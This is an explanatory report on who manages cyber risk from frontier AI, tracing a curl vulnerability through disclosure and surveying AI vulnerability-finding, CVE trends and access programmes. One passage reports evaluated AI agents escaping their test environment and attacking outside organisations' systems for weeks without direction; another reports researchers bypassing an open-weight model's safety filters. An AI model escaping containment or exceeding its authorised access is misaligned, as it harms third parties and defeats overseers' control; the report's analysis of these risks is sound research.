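# Who manages the cyber risk from frontier AI: model developers, software companies, security researchers and open-source maintainers

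## How does a software vulnerability get found, reported and fixed?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to do harm, such as crashing a machine, reading private data or running code on someone else's computer. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities, because they give an attacker nothing to use. An exploit is a working program or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, now find vulnerabilities and write exploits faster than people can check and fix the flaws, and this ability is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Managing the risk falls mostly to model developers, software companies, security researchers and open-source maintainers, who rely largely on a process for finding, reporting and fixing vulnerabilities that existed before the models.

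### The four groups

Model developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train frontier models. They decide who may use a model and for what, unless the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it. Some also look for flaws in other people's code. Software companies, or vendors, sell or distribute software and are responsible for fixing it. Outside researchers look for vulnerabilities in software they do not own. Maintainers look after open-source projects, whose source code anyone may read, change and reuse. They decide what goes into a project and release its fixes, and many are unpaid.

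The groups overlap. Google, for example, trains models, sells software and pays a team, Project Zero, to find flaws in other companies' products. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, therefore prefers to speak of roles. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* lists a finder, a reporter, a vendor, a deployer who installs the fix and sometimes a coordinator who brings the parties together. One organisation can hold several of these roles. A volunteer maintainer counts as a vendor because they do a vendor's work, though usually without a software company's resources.

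The groups all build on the same code. Open source is the dominant form of software that enterprises use, according to Zemlin (2026) in *Introducing Project Glasswing*. Zemlin heads the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. A bank that buys a commercial product therefore also gets dozens of components that the seller did not write. The people who write a component are "upstream", and the products and users that take their code are "downstream".

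The bank has a contract with the seller, but the seller usually has none with the maintainers. Node.js, for example, runs JavaScript programs on servers. Its users include NASA and Netflix, but volunteers do most of the work on it and its sister projects, according to *AI is stress-testing open source security. It's time to step up* by the OpenJS Foundation, which looks after them. These projects make no service-level agreements, the contracts in which a supplier promises to respond within a set time. When a flaw turns up in such a component, the seller owes its customer a fix but depends for it on someone who has no obligation to either of them. The licence allows the seller to patch its own copy, but the seller must then reapply the change to every later version.

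### One flaw in curl, from discovery to installation

curl is an open-source tool for moving data over the internet, and its library, libcurl, does the same job inside other programs. Billions of devices contain it, from cloud services to household gadgets, according to Help Net Security's *Behind the scenes of cURL with its founder*. Their owners often have no idea. The project warns in its security notices, for instance in curl's *CVE-2026-10536*, that many applications use libcurl without advertising the fact. In the autumn of 2026 its maintainers dealt with one of their worst vulnerabilities in years, and they documented nearly every step.

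**Discovery.** The flaw was in curl's code for handling uploads, and a malicious server could use it to corrupt the memory of a machine that was sending it a file. *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that every curl release since February 2025 had contained the flaw, so it had been on users' machines for about nineteen months. Luna Tong, who works at Anthropic, found it with the company's OSS Scanner. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes the scanner in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) as a service that runs on Anthropic's own machines and searches critical open-source code for vulnerabilities.

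A suspected flaw is worth little until somebody can trigger it. The finder normally supplies a reproducer, a small program or script that triggers the problem on demand. Tong also built a complete demonstration in which the server ran its own code on the victim's machine. Producing such proof used to be a complicated part of a researcher's job. If a report lacks a reproducer, Stenberg points out, the maintainers have to write one to understand the flaw and test the repair.

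Proving that a flaw exists and proving that it is dangerous are separate tasks. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, lists six conditions that an attacker would have to meet, including detailed knowledge of how the victim's copy of curl lays out its memory. The maintainers expect that an attempted attack would most likely just crash the program.

**Private report.** Tong sent the finding to the curl project on 15 September 2026 through HackerOne, a website that handles vulnerability reports for many organisations. Only Tong and curl's security team could see it. Reporting privately is the first step in coordinated disclosure, in which the details are published only after a fix or a deadline. The period of secrecy is called an embargo. Someone who finds many flaws must also choose between sending the code's owners bulk reports, which arrive in large numbers, and curated reports, a small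 number that the sender has checked and follows up. Stenberg asks reporters to find out first which form a project can handle.

**Triage.** Someone then has to check whether the reported vulnerability is real, how serious it is and whether the project already knows about it. At curl, a team of experienced maintainers does this. The team had seven members when Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) described the procedure. They usually send a first response within an hour. The assessment involves several members and takes between a few hours and several days. Tong's report was an easy case, and the team confirmed it within hours and rated the vulnerability High, the second-highest of curl's four severity grades.

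Most reports end in nothing, and that is where the expense lies. curl had received almost 600 of them in a little over six years by September 2025. A few months earlier Open Source Security (2025), a podcast, had put the number of confirmed vulnerabilities at 78. That is roughly one in eight. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, offer a way to count what this costs. They split the price of dealing with vulnerabilities into five parts: generating candidate reports, validating them, establishing their impact, preparing a remedy, and the work of reviewing and shipping it. The validation bill is the number of candidates $N_c$, times the hours spent on each $h_v$, times the hourly cost of the person checking $w_v$. If only a fraction $\pi_s$ of the candidates are real, then the checking cost of each real vulnerability is

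$$\frac{N_c \, h_v \, w_v}{N_c \, \pi_s} = \frac{h_v \, w_v}{\pi_s}$$

At curl's rate of one real vulnerability in every eight reports, whoever does the checking has to examine about eight reports for each real vulnerability. Cheaper searching reduces this work only if it also makes the reports quicker to check or more often right.

**Patch.** The maintainers and the reporter work together on a fix. It has to remove the cause of the flaw without breaking anything else, and even experienced people sometimes get this wrong. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what AI systems can do in vulnerability research, reports that in one study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7% had failed to remove the vulnerability completely.

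An open-source project, unlike a company with private code, can reveal a flaw before it releases the fix, because anyone can read the fix as soon as it enters the public code. Google Project Zero (2019) considers a public patch usually equivalent to public disclosure, even if it isn't labelled as a security fix. But the curl project's testing equipment works only on public code, so it cannot keep a patch hidden until the release. As a compromise, it adds fixes for serious flaws about 48 hours before the release. It no longer tries to keep flaws rated below High secret, and since 26 October 2026 it has asked people to report them publicly.

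**Release.** The curl project normally publishes a new version every eight weeks. It shortened this cycle to six because of Tong's report and released curl 8.23.0 on 14 October, 29 days after the report arrived. The maintainers could have moved faster, but Stenberg writes that they did not want to cause new problems by rushing. They also had other flaws to fix, and the release contained 24 security fixes, according to his announcement, *curl 8.23.0* (2026).

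Finishing a release takes skilled work that is largely separate from fixing the flaw. Some customers pay for long-term support of older versions, so Stenberg also prepared three releases from older branches of the code. These involved 55 separate patches, by his count in his weekly letter, *Daniel's week* (16 October 2026). The team had stopped looking at incoming reports for a few days beforehand to get the work done.

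A few outsiders learn the details of a serious flaw before the public does. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), published a week before the release, announced that a serious fix was coming but gave no details. Paying support customers and a private mailing list of operating-system distributors were to get the fix early. Distributors such as Debian package thousands of open-source programs into a complete system, and the early notice gives them time to prepare. However, CERT/CC warns that each additional party makes a leak more likely.

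**Public record.** On release day the flaw was entered as CVE-2026-92392 in the CVE list, the international public list of disclosed vulnerabilities. The number helps people confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. The curl project is authorised to assign these numbers for its own code. Its maintainers also write an advisory for each flaw, which lists the affected versions, the change that introduced the mistake and the change that fixed it, and credits the finder. Other organisations pass the news on, as CERT-FR, the French government's response team, did the same day with *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Curl* (2026).

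At this point a researcher may also earn money through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports. curl's bounty paid $86,000 for those 78 vulnerabilities, about $1,100 each, before it ended. Google paid out more than $17 million in 2025, according to Pesoli and colleagues. Both programmes pay the finder but not the maintainer who spent days on the report.

When curl is fixed, products that contain a vulnerable version stay vulnerable until they are updated too. Debian had to build a corrected package for version 13 of its system, but not for version 12, whose copy of curl was too old to contain the flaw. Every company that ships libcurl inside a product has to check whether its copy is affected and update it if so, which it can do only if it knows the library is there.

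Less urgent fixes reach users slowly. The curl project received a report of a low-severity flaw on 5 August 2026 and released a fix on 2 September, according to its *CVE-2026-18924* (2026). Weeks later, Debian's *CVE-2026-18924* page still listed both stable releases, the ones meant for everyday use, as vulnerable. Only the development versions had the fix.

**Installation.** The last step is for whoever runs the software to install the fix. The time between a fix's release and its installation is called the patch gap. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that companies can take more than six months to patch software on 90% of employees' computers. Attackers can use that time to exploit the flaw, because the information published for defenders also shows attackers where to look. In the curl case, Tong's full report, including the demonstration, became public along with the fix. The Hacker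 News had found no reports of attacks when it covered the release.

### The assumption that discovery is scarce

For 29 days, the safety of curl's users depended on nobody else finding the same mistake. Coordinated disclosure always carries this dependence. According to Lbath and colleagues, it presumes that discovery is scarce, so a second party is unlikely to find a reported vulnerability before the fix is out. When two parties independently find the same vulnerability, it is called a collision.

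The presumption was reasonable. The same survey cites an estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know or use before a fix exists, though many writers use the word more loosely for any flaw the software's developers don't know about. If rediscoveries are spread evenly over the year, the risk is about 1.4% during a typical 90-day embargo and about 0.5% during curl's 29 days, which is small compared with the benefit of a properly tested patch.

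High prices were another sign that serious vulnerabilities were hard to find. In 2024 one broker offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days, according to Pesoli and colleagues. Buyers were paying for a reliable and exclusive means of attack, which is much more than a bug, but the price also partly reflected scarcity. Few people had the expertise to find vulnerabilities, and there was far more code than they could read.

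Because few people could find vulnerabilities, it was also easier for attackers to keep the ones they knew about secret. Another study in the survey found that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before anyone disclosed the vulnerability.

Google Project Zero did not fully trust this assumption. It adopted fixed disclosure deadlines partly because it saw growing evidence that attackers were finding, or buying, many of the same flaws that researchers were reporting, and partly because secrecy without a deadline had made vendors slow. Google's researchers had let vendors decide the timing for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. The 5.7% figure also may not hold for flaws that a widely available tool can find, because it describes flaws that somebody was keeping for private use, in a period when finding them took rare skill.

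### Project Glasswing and the division of the work

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company kept the model from general release and gave selected organisations access for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing. It wrote in the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that no single organisation can solve these security problems alone, and that frontier AI developers, other software companies, security researchers, open-source maintainers and governments "all have essential roles to play".

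Few people would dispute that statement, but it doesn't specify who should do what. Anthropic left much of the detail for later, promising to work with security organisations on recommendations about disclosure, triage and patching. In the curl case, an employee of a model developer found and proved one serious flaw, and a handful of maintainers had to drop other work to check the report and ship the fix on a shortened schedule. If good reports arrive by the thousand, sharing the work will require deciding who checks them, who writes and ships the fixes, and who pays for the time.

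## What has AI changed about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities?

AI systems can now find a vulnerability, prove that it is real and write a fix without human help. In the first ten months of 2026, organisations published more than twice as many CVE records as in the same months of 2025. But measurements available by the summer did not show attackers exploiting newly disclosed flaws any sooner than before. Researchers disagree about why exploitation did not appear to speed up as disclosures rose, and about whether the supply of old flaws will run out.

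### What models can do without help

Claims about AI and security research are hard to compare because one laboratory may count a suspicious line of code as a finding, while another counts only a fix that a project has accepted. Lbath and colleagues, at the US standards institute NIST and universities in Grenoble and Maryland, built a common scale for comparing them. They collected about 53,000 sources and used AI agents to search and score them. This produced 128 dated steps, which two of the researchers reviewed by hand. When those two first scored 16 cases, they agreed with the agents on only 10. They then wrote clearer rules and had the agents score everything again, after which they agreed on 15 of 16.

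The scale separates four tasks. Discovering means finding a real vulnerability without being told where to look. Validating means confirming or rejecting a suspected vulnerability and, if it is real, producing an input that triggers it. Patching means removing the cause without breaking the software. Validating a patch means accepting correct fixes and rejecting wrong ones, including those that pass the project's tests.

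For each task, the level of autonomy depends on how much work remains for a human, as it does in the scale engineers use for self-driving cars:

- **A0:** the system contributes nothing.
- **A1:** it advises a human, who performs every action.
- **A2:** it carries out specific steps that a human sets.
- **A3:** it plans and runs the whole task, but a human prepares each target or steps in when it gets stuck.
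- **A4:** it completes the task on a given target without any human intervention.
- **A5:** it also chooses its own targets and works through many of them over long periods.

A second rating covers correctness. A system is "capable" if most of its results hold up, and "expert" if they hold up as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten where nobody has published an expert's rate. The top grade is for expert results in code that specialists and fuzzers had already examined for years. (Fuzzers are tools that feed a program vast numbers of odd inputs to make it fail.) By 7 November 2026 the best results on real software were these:

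| Task | Systems open to selected partners | Systems anyone can sign up for |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | A4, expert, in long-audited code | A4, expert |
| Validate a vulnerability | A4, expert, in long-audited code | A4, expert |
| Patch | A4, expert | A4, capable |
| Validate a patch | A4, expert | A4, capable |

Only systems inside the laboratories have reached A5. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used an unknown vulnerability to escape their test environment. Without human direction, they attacked other organisations' systems over days to weeks, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. In most of these cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin,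 2026).

AI systems could find vulnerabilities without human help before Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026. Lbath and colleagues date this ability to mid-2025, when an agent from the security company XBOW sent reports to bug bounty programmes, which judged 72% of 886 closed reports to be genuine. Two months later, another system reached 97% on Android apps. Open-weight models followed within about ten months of XBOW's agent.

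These ratings measure how many of a system's reported results are right, but nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the system overlooked. The evidence on patches is thinner. In OpenAI's Defense Factory, a patching service for partners, developers later withdrew only 0.53% of the fixes. This suggests that the fixes didn't break anything, but a patch that only partly fixes a vulnerability may never prompt a complaint.

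### How much difference did Mythos Preview make?

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found much better public support for the claim about exploitation. The paper combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index, and most of them test whether a model can build an exploit. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

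To measure discovery, Epoch counted published vulnerabilities because it had no benchmark hard enough to separate the best models. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of vulnerabilities rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase looks like the effect of a better model, but it may also reflect more spending. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending on searches.

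The curl project was a harder test because its maintainers had already run several AI scanners over the code. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and Stenberg saw no sign that its findings were better than those of the earlier tools.

Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in discovery was probably fewer false alarms and better assessment of severity. By May 2026 six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 findings from open-source code, all rated high or critical by the model. Anthropic reported that 90.6% were real. At that rate a checker examines about 1.1 reports for each real vulnerability, compared with about eight in curl's older record. The model's severity ratings were less dependable. The assessors confirmed 62.4% of the findings as high or critical, so a checker examines about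 1.6 reports for each serious vulnerability.

### From single flaws to whole networks

An attacker who exploits a vulnerability in one program usually still has to combine it with other weaknesses and move through a network. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's range that simulates a small, weakly defended company.

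The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

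The conditions favoured the attacker. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A real company's defenders would have had those five hours to notice an intruder. The test therefore doesn't measure how often such an attack would succeed against an alert organisation, but it shows that a model can work out a route that the builders of a fairly well-protected network had not put there.

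AI models have also become better at attacking real products in tests. The security company Irregular gives models real software and hardware to attack, in challenges of four difficulty grades. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rates rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top grade, Elite.

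OpenAI nevertheless rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the level above the "High" it had given earlier models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify as "Critical" by finding and exploiting zero-days of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. SecurityWeek reported that in OpenAI's own tests, the model found two zero-days by itself and took full control of a hardened operating system.

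The pace of improvement is uncertain. The AI Security Institute tracks the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

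### More vulnerabilities on record, and older ones

If models are this good at finding flaws, the effect should be visible in the CVE list. Lbath and colleagues analysed about 304,000 records published since 2018. The list gained 89,749 records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly figure rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October.

Records increased for every class of vulnerability, but six of the organisations that issue them accounted for two thirds of the increase: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. Companies and projects issued 2.8 times as many records for their own software as a year earlier. From 2019 to 2025, that number never grew more than 1.3 times in a year. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, grew 1.6 times. Code owners could always read their own code,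 so Lbath and colleagues infer that they have gained the most so far from using AI to find vulnerabilities.

The flaws were also more serious on average. The share rated critical or high, meaning at least 7 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. A change in who was publishing does not explain this, because the share also rose when the mix of issuers was held at that of 2025, from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% in July to October 2026. The rise began before 2026 and then sped up. However, records that credit an AI system were no more severe than other records from the same issuers.

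People also reported old bugs more often. In the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases, they reported 6 to 11 times as many severe bugs at least ten years old per month in July to October 2026 as in 2025. One would expect this from tools that can find bugs in heavily audited code. But most of the increase followed the general rise in reports, and old bugs' share of the dated records grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Outside the kernel, the bug's age is known for only 2 to 3% of records.

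Lbath and colleagues could tie 268 of the 2025 records to an AI finder, and 2,290 of those from January to October 2026. Those 2,290 made up between 2.4% and 2.8% of all records in each quarter, and they equal less than 5% of the year's increase. The count is a lower bound because it includes a record only if its credit, or a list published by a laboratory or vendor, named the AI system or its operator. Only 43% of all 2026 records name a finder, and researchers who use a model don't have to mention it. A company that scans its own code with AI can also publish hundreds of fixes without any of them entering the count.

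The true share could therefore be many times larger, though the records are not enough to determine how much larger. Some practitioners argue that other causes contributed to the surge. The timing, the kinds of flaw and the reports from companies that scanned their own code all fit an AI explanation, but nobody has measured AI's share directly.

### Are attacks coming sooner?

The benefit of defenders finding more vulnerabilities depends partly on how much the same AI tools help attackers. One way to check is to measure how soon attacks follow the disclosure of a vulnerability or the release of its fix. Lbath and colleagues compare three organisations' figures on this, which seem to conflict.

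Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, measures the average time from a patch to the first observed attack. It was 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 5 days in 2023 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch existed. But VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, found that the share of exploited vulnerabilities that attackers had used on or before the day of disclosure stayed flat.

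The catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, shows no trend either in how soon vulnerabilities are added. Lbath and colleagues looked at the vulnerabilities that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record. In every year from 2022 to 2026, the median time from record to listing was 2 to 5 days, and CISA listed 24% to 30% of these vulnerabilities on or before the day of the record.

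These results can all be right. Mandiant measures from the patch, while the other two measure from disclosure. Mandiant also uses a mean, and a few attacks that began months before a patch can make a mean negative while barely changing the median. Most of Mandiant's drop came by 2023, before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software, so any increase in attackers' speed began without AI.

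Anthropic researchers reported in June 2026 that, in laboratory tests, Mythos Preview could write working exploits within hours from published fixes for browser engines. An attacker who did the same could use the exploit until users' browsers were updated. In a later test on six Firefox releases, an open-weight model had similar success.

Organisations take much longer to install fixes. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. They suggest that the time to install a fix may now matter more than the time to find the flaw.

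Yet public evidence of attacks did not match the demonstrations. In 2026, exploit code appeared in public a median of 5 days after the CVE record, compared with 1 or 2 days in 2020 to 2025. The time vendors take to fix reported flaws had not noticeably changed.

Lbath and colleagues offer two interpretations. Defenders may have kept up with more numerous and more severe findings. Alternatively, attackers may not yet be using these systems at scale, or may be using them in ways that the catalogues miss. The records are not enough to distinguish between the two. The CISA figures also include only vulnerabilities that were recorded by mid-July 2026 and that somebody noticed being exploited.

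At the start of November, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) pointed to vendors fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, but experts had seen no matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

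This partly supports the second reading. Attackers have begun to use AI, but the NCSC describes them doing familiar things faster, more cheaply and against more targets. Counting the days between a new CVE record and the first attack on that flaw would miss most of this activity, because the weaknesses are old. Defenders may also have kept up with the newly discovered flaws. David Chismon, an NCSC official, doubts that this balance will last, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

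### Will the vulnerabilities run out?

Some practitioners expect the surge of findings to end once AI systems have searched the existing code. Others reply that fixing bugs one at a time will never eliminate them all. Who is right depends on whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful, a question the security writer Bruce Schneier raised in 2014. Each fix leaves attackers with noticeably less to use if a program contains only a few vulnerabilities, but if it contains a great many, an attacker who loses one can soon find another.

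Research from before the AI systems is mixed on whether finding flaws depletes the supply. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2005 study that found no clear depletion in mature software, and a 2006 study in which discoveries in OpenBSD, an operating system, declined after years of audits. Their own data show no sign of depletion, as the number of new CVE records was still rising in October 2026. The optimists could still be right, because if people search a limited stock of flaws faster and faster, the number found will rise for a while before it falls.

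They also sketch how the surge might end, based on how the number of findings changed after fuzzing and systematic audits came into use. In that scenario, findings peak when the optimists expect and then halve every 10 to 24 months. The scenario assumes a peak, so it isn't evidence that one is coming. Even if the optimists are right, with the slower decline people would still be reporting flaws at half the peak rate two years after the peak.

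A program can still contain serious flaws after an AI system has searched it, as the curl project illustrates. Mythos Preview had examined curl's code by June 2026 and reported one minor vulnerability. The upload flaw that Tong reported in September had been in the code since February 2025. Even a thorough search in mid-2024 could not have caught it, because the faulty code had not yet been added.

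## What do the developers of frontier models do, and whom do they help first?

Developers of frontier models have four main ways to reduce the cyber risk from their models. They can withhold a model from general release, give vetted defenders early access, block harmful requests in public versions, and use the model themselves to search other people's code. These choices determine who gets help first. In 2026, Anthropic first helped mostly large American technology companies. Many operators of power, water and healthcare systems got access about two months later, and independent researchers could not apply for access to the company's strongest models until October.

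### Project Glasswing, from 12 partners to about 200

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because, it wrote in May, no company had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model. In the meantime, it set up Project Glasswing to use the model for defence. The twelve launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them.

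Members could search their own code and open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After those credits, members would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it returned. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Partners were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

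IBM joined in May. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. Many came from industries that had little representation at first, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not publish their names either, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

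Companies from China and Russia could not join Glasswing. Anthropic does not offer its services in either country, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study of the programme's effects, these rules excluded Huawei, Lenovo, Yandex and Kaspersky. The rules are older than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic did not write them for Glasswing. But Huawei and Lenovo, which sell their products around the world, had to look for flaws with weaker models.

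Independent researchers were also left out. By Mosk's count, individuals with no stated affiliation had found about a third of the flaws publicly recorded before the launch in the launch partners' and IBM's products.

After Glasswing's June expansion, roughly 200 organisations had access. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. By that estimate, Glasswing had reached at most about one in a thousand.

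### From a closed list to levels of access

In June Anthropic also released two successors to Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 for vetted users and Fable 5 for everyone. Fable 5 blocked "dual-use" security work, which can help attackers as well as defenders. Within days the US government restricted access to both models and Anthropic suspended Fable 5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

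By August Anthropic was widening access in a different way. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from people who can give a model instructions directly, and that a customer who receives only a finished product, such as a patch, has much less chance to misuse the model. Anthropic therefore let business customers have Mythos 5 scan their own code through a tool called Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes but doesn't let customers ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build the model into their products on the same principle.

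On 6 October the company opened Mythos models to applicants through its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously covered only less capable models. Glasswing's members moved into the programme's top tier.

OpenAI started earlier and admitted more users. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests for legitimate security work. The scheme then became part of Daybreak, a wider set of security products. In June OpenAI argued that the best defensive tools should not be limited to a few organisations.

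By September, Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, and aimed to use it all within six months. It gave priority to defenders with small budgets, including water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. Glasswing had reached most of these organisations late or not at all.

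Daybreak includes Defense Factory, which continuously scans an organisation's code, investigates what it finds and prepares patches for people to review. OpenAI has published the design so that others can build their own version.

The access rules of the two companies, as set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and on OpenAI's help pages, are now similar:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it covers |
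|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Checking vulnerabilities, analysing malware, responding to attacks |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
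| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Checking vulnerabilities, reviewing code, testing patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research, with specialised models |

Both companies let individuals apply only for the lowest tier. At Anthropic, that tier includes the Mythos models, with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. OpenAI's lowest tier, Daybreak Blue, gives individuals fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards. Even organisations with Daybreak Red need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most specialised model.

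### Safeguards on models that anyone can download

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can check each request, block it and close the user's account. None of this works with an open-weight model, because people can run it on their own machines and modify it.

Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, announced its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai added filters for risky requests and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company also held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told the journalists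 Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the filters between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, though other techniques might work. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

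A developer could instead try to limit what an open-weight model learns by leaving material about cyberattacks out of its training data. Unlike a filter on requests, this limit would be part of the model that people download.

But hacking skill doesn't come only from texts about hacking. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's abilities to its general skill in coding and reasoning, and did not train it specifically to find vulnerabilities. If the same is true of other models, developers may not be able to remove much of the hacking skill without making a model worse at programming, one of the main things customers want it for.

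### Searching other people's code

A developer can also use a model to help projects without giving anyone access to it. By May 2026 Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, and its OSS Scanner later found the upload flaw in curl.

Google has done this for longer. Its Big Sleep agent reported previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software as early as 2024, including memory flaws in SQLite, a widely used database program. Big Sleep sends curated reports, and its public tracker listed only 87 by October 2026. A second agent, CodeMender, writes fixes. It tests whether each patch removes the cause of the flaw without breaking anything else, and passes on only those that succeed. By October 2025 it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, according to Lbath and colleagues.

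A tested fix leaves a maintainer with less work than a report alone, but someone still has to review the fix. Projects get this help only if a model developer chooses to scan them.

### How much time does staged release buy?

The case for releasing a model in stages is that it gives defenders time. If a new model can find and exploit flaws that older ones cannot, the owners of important software can use it to fix some of those flaws before attackers get anything similar. This works only if the model is well ahead of what others have and defenders finish the repairs before others catch up.

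In the spring, Mythos Preview was well ahead of other models at building exploits. Mosk cites ExploitBench, a test in which models try to turn known flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 38.1 for the best Claude model then open to the public and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, Z.ai's model from June. Its lead in finding flaws was less clear. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without it. The restriction therefore mainly withheld the ability to build exploits, which is more dangerous in an attacker's hands than the ability to find flaws.

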